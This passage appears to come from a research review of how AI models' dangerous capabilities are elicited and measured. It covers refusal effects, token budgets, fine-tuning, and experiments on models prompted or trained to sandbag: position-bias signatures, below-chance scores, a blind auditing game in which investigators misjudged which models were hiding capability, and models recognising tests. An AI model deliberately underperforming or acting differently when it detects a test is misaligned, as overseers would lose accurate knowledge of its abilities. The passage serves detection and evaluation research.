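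Hua and colleagues' judge agreed almost perfectly with people on GPQA (a kappa of 0.98). On NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories, the kappa was only 0.67, and agreement among the human markers was barely higher, at 0.69. Checking which option a model chose is easy, but open answers about a laboratory procedure leave more room for disagreement, so testers can't assume that a judge will work well on one format because it does on the other.

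### Refusals with and without answer options

How often a model refuses also depends on the format. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave all 3,668 WMDP questions to two small models, with and without the answer options. Without the options, Llama-3.1-8B refused in 3,713 of 36,680 replies (10%) and Qwen3-8B in 375 of 29,344 (1.3%). With the options and an instruction to reply with only a letter, both models almost never refused. The open-ended rates are approximate because the researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, a method that had given Gringras misleading results on longer and more varied replies.

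The instruction to give only a letter makes Llama much less likely to refuse. The researchers tested 154 questions that Llama usually refused in the open format but answered correctly as multiple choice. When they showed the options without the instruction, the probability that the reply would begin with "I", the usual first word of a refusal, was about 50%. Adding the instruction cut it to about 5%.

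Epifantsev and colleagues argue that, inside the model, choosing an answer letter competes with refusing. When they disabled ten of the attention heads (small components of the network) that contribute most to the answer letters, Llama's probability of refusing rose from under 1% to about 5%. This supports their explanation, but the effect is small and they did not find it in Qwen.

A format that prevents refusals is an advantage in a test of knowledge, but the resulting score gives no information about whether the model would refuse the same question from an ordinary user.

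### Scores with and without refusals

In 2026, some frontier models refused almost none of a set of biology prompts, while others refused nearly all of them. Testers therefore need to report how many questions a model refused and how they scored those refusals.

Suppose a model is correct on 60% of the questions it answers. The table shows its score at different refusal rates. The last column gives the range of scores it could have had if it had answered every question, from getting all the ones it refused wrong to getting them all right.

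| Share refused | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals left out | Possible score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 60% | 57% to 62% |
| 10% | 54% | 60% | 54% to 64% |
| 50% | 30% | 60% | 30% to 80% |
| 90% | 6% | 60% | 6% to 96% |

The range of possible scores is as wide as the refusal rate. If a model refuses 5% of the questions, the scoring rule matters only when the result is near a threshold. If it refuses 90%, neither score supports a claim that the model lacks the capability, because it has answered only one question in ten.

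Refusals had a small effect on Beam's results on World-Class Biology, a test with 96 open-ended questions. The model refused 4.9% of the time and scored 37.9% with refusals counted as wrong, or 39.8% with refusals excluded. The difference moved it from eighth place to sixth among 13 models. An unreleased model that SecureBio tested refused nothing on the Virology Capabilities Test, so its score of 52% needs no correction for refusals.

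Epifantsev and colleagues' results offer some support for leaving refusals out. In multiple choice, both small models did about as well on questions they often refused in the open format as on questions they never refused, so the refused questions were not unusually hard or easy. It is unclear whether the same holds for frontier models.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. On World-Class Biology, Reflection counted only explicit statements of unwillingness. On its separate test of whether models refuse hazardous requests, Reflection also counted replies that offered only general background or a safer alternative. Such a reply would count as a wrong answer on World-Class Biology, so it would look like ignorance even after testers excluded refusals.

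Testing a helpful-only model avoids most of these problems. SecureBio's testers had both a launch candidate and a helpful-only version of it for the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. With both versions, testers can measure how much refusals lower a score instead of estimating it from the questions the model answered.

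## Experiments on elicitation

A helpful-only model doesn't refuse, but it may still score lower than it could because it has no tools, too few tokens or an unhelpful prompt. Testers measure this shortfall, called the elicitation gap, by comparing the same model's scores on the same task with and without an aid.

### A procedure for measuring the gap

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for the institute's own researchers. They establish a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results, and run a small pilot. They then fix gross failures and try aids such as better prompts, a command line, internet access, or several copies of the model that criticise each other's answers. They also report the aids that didn't help, so colleagues don't repeat the work.

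The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers from a group of government bodies, cites this protocol and recommends splitting the questions into three sets that don't overlap. With the 108 questions of ProtocolQA, the laboratory troubleshooting test, the procedure could look like this:

1. Take four questions and read the model's replies closely, looking for faults such as misunderstood instructions.
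2. Tune on 80 other questions. Change one aid at a time, keep the model and the scoring the same, and record every change, including the ones you discard.
3. Run the baseline and the best set-up on the 24 questions that nobody has looked at. The difference between the two scores is the measured gap.

Without held-out questions, testers would mistake luck for better elicitation. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% with each of twenty prompts, and a tester tries them all on the same 80 questions. Each score has a standard error of 5.6 points, so if the results are independent, the best prompt will score about 60% on average, even though it would average 50% on new questions.

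Splitting the questions makes scores less precise. A score near 50% on 24 questions has a standard error of 10 points, which could hide most of the gains described below. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions in each set matters more. A tester using WMDP's 1,273 biology questions could tune on 200 and keep more than 1,000 for the final run.

Testers also need to try aids in combination, because changing one at a time can miss gains that need two together. For example, web search alone might add 2 points because the model runs out of tokens while reading, and a larger token budget alone might add 1 point because the model has nothing to read, but both together might add 12.

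### Larger token budgets on cyber tasks

Until late 2025, giving a model more tokens rarely changed its score on cyber tasks, because many models got stuck early. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which UK AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that newer models make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

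Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points. In the study's hypothetical example, a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That budget increase is 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5 points, and another would bring the score to about 35% if the pattern held.

To decide whether such a curve has levelled off, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare the score at the largest budget with the score at half that budget:

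gain per tenfold increase = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

A curve counts as flat here if the result is below one percentage point. None of the ten models tested had a flat curve at 50 million tokens on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. All ten scores are therefore lower bounds, even though the token budget was far larger than most testers use.

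Small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first. UK AISI's simulated network The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into completely. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that every model failed, even though some could succeed with more tokens.

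The institute also estimates a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so a fixed small budget also makes progress look slower than it is.

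Cost is a weak reason to stop attempts early. A 50-million-token attempt cost UK AISI about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,600 per model.

More tokens don't always help, though. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, but substantially raising the limit hardly improved its score. A model that runs out of tokens might therefore have failed even with more. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose unevenly with spending, and that higher spending did not meaningfully improve results on a test of defensive security work.

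A gap can also disappear because the test is too easy. UK AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite with only 2.5 million tokens. A larger token budget can add almost nothing to their scores on those tasks, though it might help on harder ones.

### Larger budgets in other subjects

McFadyen and colleagues did not test hazardous biology, but two of their tests resemble a knowledge test with open answers. Humanity's Last Exam covers expert knowledge in many subjects, and HealthBench tests medical advice. The table compares six models' results under the usual budget and a much larger one.

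| Test | Usual and larger budget, in tokens | Average gain in points | Models still improving at the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 | One of six without feedback |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
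| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| HealthBench | 16,000 and 10 million | 0.3 | None |

The gain on TerminalBench was small, but the budget was only 37% larger, so the curve still counts as rising. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The contrast between the two knowledge tests is more useful here, because it means testers can't assume that scores on a biology test will level off early just because it consists of questions and answers. They have to run the test with a larger budget to find out.

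### Repeated attempts

In the same experiment, models could submit answers repeatedly. Counting a task as solved if any submission was right, rather than only the first, raised scores by between 6 points (FrontierMath) and 17 points (Humanity's Last Exam). Models made 90% of the gain within three submissions on FrontierMath but needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Part of the gain from repeated submissions depends on telling the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. An attacker trying to break into a computer gets the feedback immediately, since the attack either works or fails. Someone doing a biology experiment may wait weeks for it, so the score with feedback is a poor guide to how much a model could help them.

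McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam before they began. A model that knows nothing will answer a four-option question correctly within four tries if it never repeats an answer, and three independent guesses will include the right answer 58% of the time. Any rule that gives credit for one success in several attempts therefore measures persistence on a multiple-choice test, though it can measure real ability on a task with no list of answers.

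On multiple-choice questions, testers can take a majority vote over repeated answers. Voting helps only if the model already picks the right answer more often than any other. If a model picks the right letter 45% of the time and no other letter more than 30%, voting over many answers will raise its accuracy on that question to nearly 100%. If it picks one wrong letter 50% of the time and the right one 40%, voting will make it wrong almost every time.

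### Hints, worked examples and reasoning

An aid can help so much that it does part of the task. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the capability itself. Under this definition, a prompt can ask a model to translate like a professional but can't include a French dictionary.

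Hints can improve agents' performance on cyber tasks. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), telling agents which web addresses were vulnerable raised their average success in three attempts by 12 points, and more detailed hints added only 3. On tasks that begin inside a network, a map of the network added nothing, while hints about particular flaws added 13 points. These gains show where agents get stuck, but they count towards the elicitation gap only if an attacker would have the same information.

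Worked examples made no significant difference in Ivanov and Volkov's experiment with paired WMDP questions. In Hanna and Feng's experiment, reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 1 to 7 points. McFadyen and colleagues capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks at that length.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Testing an open-weight model as released provides little evidence of what a determined attacker could fine-tune it to do. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

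The biology scores rose substantially on many tests, but the size of the increase depended on the format. On a test that required long written answers about biological threats, the ordinary model scored about 0% because it refused every time, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the approximate expert baseline of 20%. On the short-answer version of ProtocolQA, the fine-tuned version stayed below the expert baseline of 54%. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on a multiple-choice test of practical know-how, but lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests.

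Most of the gain came from ending refusals and from web browsing. Voting over repeated answers added nothing on the multiple-choice test, so the gains from that method had levelled off. The gains from fine-tuning may not have levelled off, since Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data were limited and that more training on relevant texts could raise the scores further.

OpenAI had a stake in the results because they contributed to its decision to release the model. SecureBio's tests are somewhat reassuring, because on average across four of them, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold.

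Fine-tuning barely changed the cyber scores. The score on professional capture-the-flag tasks rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every model scored 0% on simulated networks unless it received hints. Three other methods added no more than 4 points each. Removing refusals and adding browsing, which helped most in biology, made little difference here because the original model had never refused these tasks and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

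Repeated attempts could still get an attacker further. To estimate how far, Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to the capture-the-flag results:

share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α measures how independent the attempts are. If p is 5% and α is 1, a hundred attempts will almost certainly include a success. If α is 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones, and the chance of at least one success is 40%. The fitted curve reaches 75% after 367 attempts. An attacker could make that many when searching public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

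The cyber result may not hold for newer models. Many of gpt-oss's failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and stopping too soon. These are weaknesses of agents in general, and UK AISI's results suggest that later models keep making progress for much longer.

### Password-locked models

When fine-tuning doesn't raise a score, testers can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the method failed to bring it out. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models whose hidden ability they knew. They trained a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the model's score when given the password.

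Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more to learn from and is harder to memorise. The letter of the correct option out of four carries at most two bits of information, while a working program contains hundreds of correct choices.

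The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When trained on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weak model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their real level. Anthropic had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude to fine-tune Claude 3 for its dangerous-capability tests. Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from such tests.

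Testers without good demonstrations can instead train the model by rewarding its correct attempts. This usually worked for code, but it did poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak model, because there were few correct solutions to reward.

These locks may be easier to open than real ones. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models with the lock from the start, instead of adding it later, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. The larger models also had no special protection against clever prompts, so the study couldn't show how well prompting works.

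### The Elicitation Game and the choice of method

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities in models, some of which were built to resist elicitation. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on code generation, only fine-tuning recovered it in the more resistant models.

One possible reason is that a written answer gives the model many more chances to make a mistake. If a prompt gets a model to choose each token correctly 99% of the time, a one-letter answer will almost always be right, but a 200-token program in which every token matters will be right only about 13% of the time. Prompting might therefore elicit correct one-letter answers but not correct programs.

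The answer format determines which elicitation method is enough. One study found multiple choice easier to unlock with a prompt, but the other found that it needs far more examples to unlock by fine-tuning. Even if prompts bring out everything a model knows on WMDP, a tester can't conclude that they will also bring out its best laboratory procedures or working exploits. For those, the tester should fine-tune, and a few excellent demonstrations may work better than hundreds of mediocre ones.

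Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, confirmed that a single demonstration also works on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. One correct example from the test itself restored the full performance of every model they had trained to underperform, while training on other tasks, where the models weren't underperforming, did not. The single example also raised the scores of some honest models, which makes it harder to detect a model that is hiding its ability. But a claim that a model lacks an ability has to use the higher score, whatever the reason for the rise.

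### Models made to forget

Unlearning can unintentionally leave a model in a similar state. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of research in which training meant to remove dangerous capabilities only hid them, and other prompts could still bring them out. Such a model may score low in the format its developer used to check the unlearning and higher in another.

Differences between formats can be large even when a model has no hidden knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model scored 40% on WMDP's biology questions when it could see the answer options and about chance when it couldn't, probably in large part because it lost the clues in the options. A gap of that size in an unlearned model would be a reason to investigate, but not proof that the knowledge had survived.

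Fine-tuning is hard to interpret here too, because it may teach the knowledge again instead of uncovering it. A large jump in score after a single example suggests that the model already had the knowledge, since one demonstration can't teach it virology. A rise after thousands of examples could come from either teaching or uncovering.

### When elicitation supports an inability claim

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can't set an upper bound on what a model can do. But Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* that testers can set one for a particular deployment if they can defend two comparisons, one between themselves and the people who might misuse the model, and one between the model's behaviour in the test and its behaviour in use.

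A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get a dangerous result, the terrorists probably can't either. Elicitation methods improve, so the developer has to repeat the test from time to time, which works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers. Redwood Research doubts that any team could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which can work on a model once its weights are published.

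For the comparison between test and use, a developer could prompt a helpful-only model. The argument is that training it to be helpful removes most habits that lower scores, such as an aversion to harmful tasks, because those habits would have shown up during the training as well. It doesn't cover a model that underperforms only on the few tests that matter most. To rule that out, the developer can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and defend three claims:

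1. If the model underperforms on the test questions, it also underperforms on the training questions.
2. The training penalises underperformance.
3. The penalty is enough to remove it, on the test questions too.

Redwood Research objects to all three. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and puts five in the training set and five in the test set. A model could underperform on just one task, and if that task is in the test set, the model is never trained on it. Taylor and colleagues' results support this concern, since their models still underperformed after training on the wrong tasks.

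The second claim fails if the model can outperform the people who teach it. Human demonstrators can't show a model how to do something they can't do, and human graders may not recognise it. Models also work differently from people. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, they checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so copying a human could make them perform worse. Weak demonstrations had much the same effect in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments.

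The third claim has the most evidence. Redwood Research reasons that "don't underperform" is a simple rule, like "don't refuse", so a model should learn it from few examples. Experiments on password-locked models mostly support this. But researchers built those models to underperform, and a model that learned to underperform by itself might be harder to change. The experiments also can't cover an ability that nobody knows how to unlock, because there would be no password score to compare with.

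A developer needs to prove less of this if its model cannot underperform selectively. Redwood Research thought that models at the time could not, in which case prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. Taylor and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that frontier models already had many of the abilities needed to underperform selectively, so a developer can no longer assume that its model cannot.

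If a model's score on a cybersecurity test is still rising at 50 million tokens, an attacker who uses more tokens than the testers did will get more out of it, even if the model is honest. The developer can then claim only that the model failed with the budget, tools and answer format tested. OpenAI could fairly say in 2025 that gpt-oss couldn't break into its simulated networks without hints, but not that it would fail with every agent program someone might later build around the published weights.

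## Experiments with models told or trained to score low

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that language models can be prompted or trained to do badly on WMDP while keeping their scores on general tests. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on AI scheming, describes one of the prompts, which told the model to give a wrong answer if the right one might provide dangerous information. The model followed the instruction. The experiment showed that models can hold back some answers and give others, but not that they would do so unasked.

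A single wrong letter looks the same whether a model is sandbagging or ignorant, so later researchers looked for two possible signs of sandbagging across a whole test. One is a score below chance, which suggests that the model is avoiding correct answers. The other is unusually many answers on one or two letters.

### Three small models that never fell below chance

Cacioli looked for scores below chance in the first of two studies from April 2026. Both were preregistered, meaning Cacioli published the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics). Cacioli told them in the prompt that they were being evaluated and should deliberately underperform, as if they were much weaker models. They had to reply with a single letter.

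Cacioli had predicted scores significantly below the 10% chance level in at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject, but found none. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama in law.

Qwen and Phi barely complied when told to do badly. They gave the same answer as under normal instructions on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject, and Qwen's law score rose slightly. Llama changed between half and three quarters of its answers, mostly by favouring letters in the middle of the list, and its scores fell by 11 to 19 points. It chose E for 31.8% of its answers and F for 26.1%, whereas an even spread would give each letter 10%. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, Llama scored 33 points higher when told to do badly than when told to answer normally.

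When Cacioli gave the models a more precise instruction, to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen and Phi scored between 2.4% and 5.4% in physics, psychology and economics. In law they stayed near chance, at 12.0% and 8.4%. So both models could avoid correct answers, but telling them to "deliberately underperform" didn't make them do so. Llama did not fall below chance with either instruction.

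The test also left a weak model little room to fall. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers, avoids the correct option on all of those questions, and guesses blindly among m options on the rest. Its expected score is then

lowest expected score = (1 − k)/m

Llama scored 26.4% in law under normal instructions, or k = 18% after the correction for guessing. If it had avoided every correct answer it knew, it would have scored about 8%, but Cacioli's standard required about 6%. A model with partial knowledge can score lower than this formula suggests, because it can also avoid options that merely look plausible. Even so, the absence of very low scores in law and physics is weak evidence about whether Llama was avoiding answers, and the pattern of answer letters is more informative.

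### The same questions with the options rotated

The answers could have bunched on E and F because the question writers tended to put tempting wrong answers in the middle of the list. A model trying to fail would then have picked those letters for their content. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, using the same questions and models but rotating each question's ten options by a random number of places.

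The study measures how evenly a model spreads its answers over the letters with response-position entropy:

entropy = −Σ q(c) log q(c) / log m

Here q(c) is the share of the model's answers that are letter c, and m is the number of options. The result is 1 if the model uses every letter equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. On a four-option test, a model that picks C 70% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.68.

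| Model | Entropy, normal | Entropy, told to underperform | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, told to underperform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.972 | 0.681 | 38.0% | 21.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.969 | 0.974 | 45.1% | 43.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.988 | 0.983 | 43.0% | 40.5% |

These figures are for the original option order. Qwen and Phi again barely complied, so all the study's evidence on deliberate underperformance comes from one model, Llama. Llama chose E for 51.2% of its answers in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation, even though every question then had a different option at E. With the options rotated, it scored 72.1% when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when the correct answer was at A.

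Cacioli's main preregistered test nevertheless failed. It required Llama to choose the same letter before and after the rotation on more than half of the questions, but Llama did so on only 37.3%. On 19.7%, it chose the same answer as before, under its new letter. If Llama had picked letters at random, in proportion to how often it chose each one overall, it would have repeated the letter on about 31% of questions. The evidence therefore suggests that Llama strongly favoured the middle letters overall, but not that it had a fixed letter for each question.

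Llama's answers also still reflected some of its knowledge. It chose E on half of all questions but on 72% of those where E was correct, and it also chose F and G more often when they were correct. A model avoiding correct answers would have chosen these letters less often when they were correct. This explains why Llama's score fell towards chance without going below it.

The size of the effect differed between the two studies. In the first, Llama's entropy fell only to 0.793, with the same questions in the same order. A tester therefore can't treat either figure as standard for a sandbagging model.

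### Models trained down to a target score

Position collapse also occurs when researchers lower a score by training. Gan and colleagues (November 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate a smaller model from the same family. The training produced a small set of extra weights whose effect the researchers could scale up or down. On 492 ordinary multiple-choice questions from school and academic tests, they could lower accuracy from about 90% to a chosen level by adjusting this scale. On new questions, accuracy missed the targets by an average of 1.9 points.

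The model's errors looked less and less like a weaker model's as the score fell. The researchers looked at its new errors, meaning wrong answers to questions that the original model got right, and counted how often it chose each letter. When the trained model was about as accurate as the smaller one, at 75%, 46% of its new errors were D, while no letter made up more than 28% of the smaller model's. At the deepest setting, 97% of the new errors were D, and the score was 23.7%, the share of questions whose correct answer was D. The same procedure pushed two Llama models towards A, so the favoured letter depends on the model.

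Gan and colleagues traced much of the loss to a simple change in the scores that the model gives each letter before converting them to probabilities. At a moderate setting, training raised D's score by an average of 1.14, which makes D about three times as likely relative to a letter whose score is unchanged. The other letters' scores moved by at most 0.4. The answers that changed were mostly on questions where the model had been undecided. The scores of its top two letters were 1.07 apart on those questions, compared with 4.99 on the others.

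The researchers then estimated the average shift on half of the questions and subtracted it on the other half. This recovered 52% to 59% of the lost accuracy in two versions of the model, so the model had kept much of the knowledge it appeared to lack. In one version, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 73.2%, and the share of answers on D fell from 70% to 13%.

The trained model also failed on different questions from the smaller model. Their overall accuracy was about the same, but the trained model solved 41% of the hardest third of the questions, while the smaller model solved 15%. The trained model got more of the easier questions wrong. A tester who has difficulty ratings could look for this pattern as well as for a favoured letter.

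Gan and colleagues found neither sign when they used the same method on tasks where Qwen had to write structured commands for software tools. Qwen's errors closely resembled the smaller model's. These tasks have no single letter to favour, but they also differ from multiple-choice questions in length, content and grading. Multiple choice may therefore make some kinds of artificial weakness easier to spot, even though it measures practical ability less well.

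### Claude and Gemini below the answer-key floor

Gan and colleagues also asked two frontier models to answer at a chosen percentage of their ability. The answer-key floor, the lowest score expected from a model whose answer letters are unrelated to the correct ones, was 23.7%. The table gives their scores on 250 questions.

| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
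| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | No result |

Neither model came close to the lower targets. A model that had really lost its knowledge would still have answered about 60 questions correctly by chance, but at their lowest, Claude and Gemini answered only three correctly, so the letters they chose must have been related to the correct answers. Claude's 22.4%, however, is only three questions below the floor, well within ordinary variation.

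An extremely low score can be used to estimate how much a model knows. If a model avoids every answer it knows and guesses on the rest, a score of 1.2% on a four-option test means that it guessed on about 5% of the questions and knew the answers to the other 95%. This is close to what Claude's and Gemini's normal scores imply.

The contrast with Cacioli's small models has several possible causes. Claude and Gemini knew almost all of the answers, so their scores had more room to drop. They were also given a numerical target instead of a general request to underperform. But Qwen3.5-4B knew most of the answers too, and when Gan and colleagues asked it to answer at 40% of its ability on the same questions, it still scored 89.6%. This suggests that the models respond differently to such requests. Cacioli's results with the "least likely" instruction suggest that some small models can avoid correct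 answers but need to be told exactly what to do. No experiment has yet varied model size, knowledge and instruction separately.

Scores below chance can reveal a model that is failing on purpose, but only on tests where guessing scores well above zero. On a four-option test with a balanced key, a model that knows 40% of the answers, avoids those answers and guesses on the rest would score about 15%, clearly below the 25% expected by chance. On multiple-response and open-ended questions, a model that doesn't know the answers scores near zero anyway, so this check doesn't work for the Virology Capabilities Test or the short-answer version of ProtocolQA.

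### Two ways to misread the letters

A tester could mistake position bias caused by sandbagging for ordinary weakness. After correcting for guessing, the tester would estimate from Llama's score of 21.7% that it knew 13% of the answers, compared with 31% from its normal score. Rotating the options and averaging the scores would not solve this, because a model that ignores most of what it knows scores low in every rotation. Averaging can also hide the bias if the tester discards the results for each letter.

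Correcting for letter preference is more useful. In Gan and colleagues' experiment, removing the shift raised one model's accuracy by 21 points. In Ok and colleagues' study of ordinary models, asking questions in both forward and reverse order raised accuracy by only 2.8 points on average. The methods and models differ, but a gain of 20 points would be a good reason to distrust the original score.

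The opposite mistake is to take ordinary position bias for sandbagging. Phi chose J for 18.8% of its answers in Cacioli's first study, almost twice an even share, although nobody had asked it to do badly. Honest models can have a much stronger bias on a hard test. Suppose an honest model always picks C when it doesn't know the answer to a four-option question. If it knows 90% of the answers, it picks C about 33% of the time, and the entropy of its answers is 0.99. If it knows only 20%, it picks C 85% of the time, and the entropy falls to 0.42.

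This matters for dangerous-capability tests because they are meant to be hard. A model could spread its answers evenly across the letters on general questions but favor one letter on virology questions, either because it is sandbagging or because it doesn't know any virology. None of the small open models in Gan and colleagues' comparison group put more than 30% of its answers on one letter, but these models got at least half of the questions right. Cacioli warns that the false-positive rate of response-position entropy is unknown, and that other high-pressure prompts might also lower the entropy.

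Scoring errors can make a model appear to prefer one letter or to score below chance. For example, if a program records unreadable replies as A, the model will seem to favour A.

A model could also underperform without leaving either sign.

### A blind test of the testers

Taylor and colleagues (December 2025) tested how well a team of investigators could find sandbagging models. A second team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests. The investigators had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal signals. They classified only one of the five models correctly.

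The investigators were at least 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging. One of these, Baobab, had harmless quirks such as overusing double negatives and repeating the options in multiple-choice questions. Another, Yew, was a small model that looked weak for its size because the second team had added layers that did nothing. The investigators wrote that they were confident that only one model should be deployed, and it was one of the two that underperformed.

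Comparing each model with a small one known to be honest could also mislead the investigators. The small model won or drew 97% of its tic-tac-toe games, better than some much larger models, so an honest large model could look as if it were holding back.

In a second phase, the investigators had another 80 hours and could train the models. They identified the sandbagging model they had missed and cleared one of the honest models, but they lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other sandbagging model, which left two out of five correct. Later analysis suggests that training that other sandbagging model on a correct example from the test where it underperformed would have exposed it, but the investigators ran out of time to do this.

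The result comes from one team and five models, so it is weak evidence of how often investigators would make such mistakes in general. The sandbagging models may also have been unusually hard to catch, because the researchers had trained them directly to underperform. A model that decides to sandbag while reasoning might leave evidence in its written reasoning. Still, the false accusations are a warning against treating any odd behaviour on a test as a sign of intent. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers remove possible sandbagging by training models on the test task, which doesn't require detecting the sandbagging first.

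### Whether multiple choice gives the test away

A model can only underperform selectively on tests if it can recognise them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A question with four lettered options looks like an exam, and few people write to a chatbot that way.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used a probe on Llama-3.1-8B. The probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal signals, learned to tell exam questions from ordinary user messages. Another model then rewrote ordinary messages as multiple-choice questions or other exam-style problems. The probe classified 94.5% of these as tests, but almost none of the messages rewritten in a formal academic tone. A new probe, trained on examples in which format and purpose varied separately, classified only 7.2% of the exam-style messages as tests.

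The model's internal signals clearly reflect the format, but a probe that reacts to format is poor evidence that the model has concluded it is being tested. The second probe is also inconclusive, since it may have learned to recognise the datasets that the messages came from. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that changing the wording used to build a probe can reverse the finding on whether larger models are more aware of tests than smaller ones.

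Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models whether a prompt came from a test and why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the stated reasons. In models with around 12 billion, they made up about 60%, and most of the other reasons involved remembering a known test or working out the purpose of the prompt. A model's stated reasons may not be what drove its answer, but when the researchers edited the prompts to remove test-like features, the models changed between 39% and 60% of their verdicts from test to real use.

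Larger models recognise tests in many formats. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to separate test transcripts from real conversations and coding sessions. The tests included WMDP's biology questions and agent tasks such as Cybench. Given a random pair of one test and one real conversation, each model would correctly pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models often recognised agent tasks as well as they recognised questions and answers, so removing the options from a question probably won't stop a frontier model from recognising it as a test.

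The format of the question also affects measures of evaluation awareness. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 whether certain software tasks came from a benchmark, it nearly always said yes, but when they asked whether the purpose of the same tasks was practical or to measure performance, it nearly always said practical.

### Test awareness and capability scores

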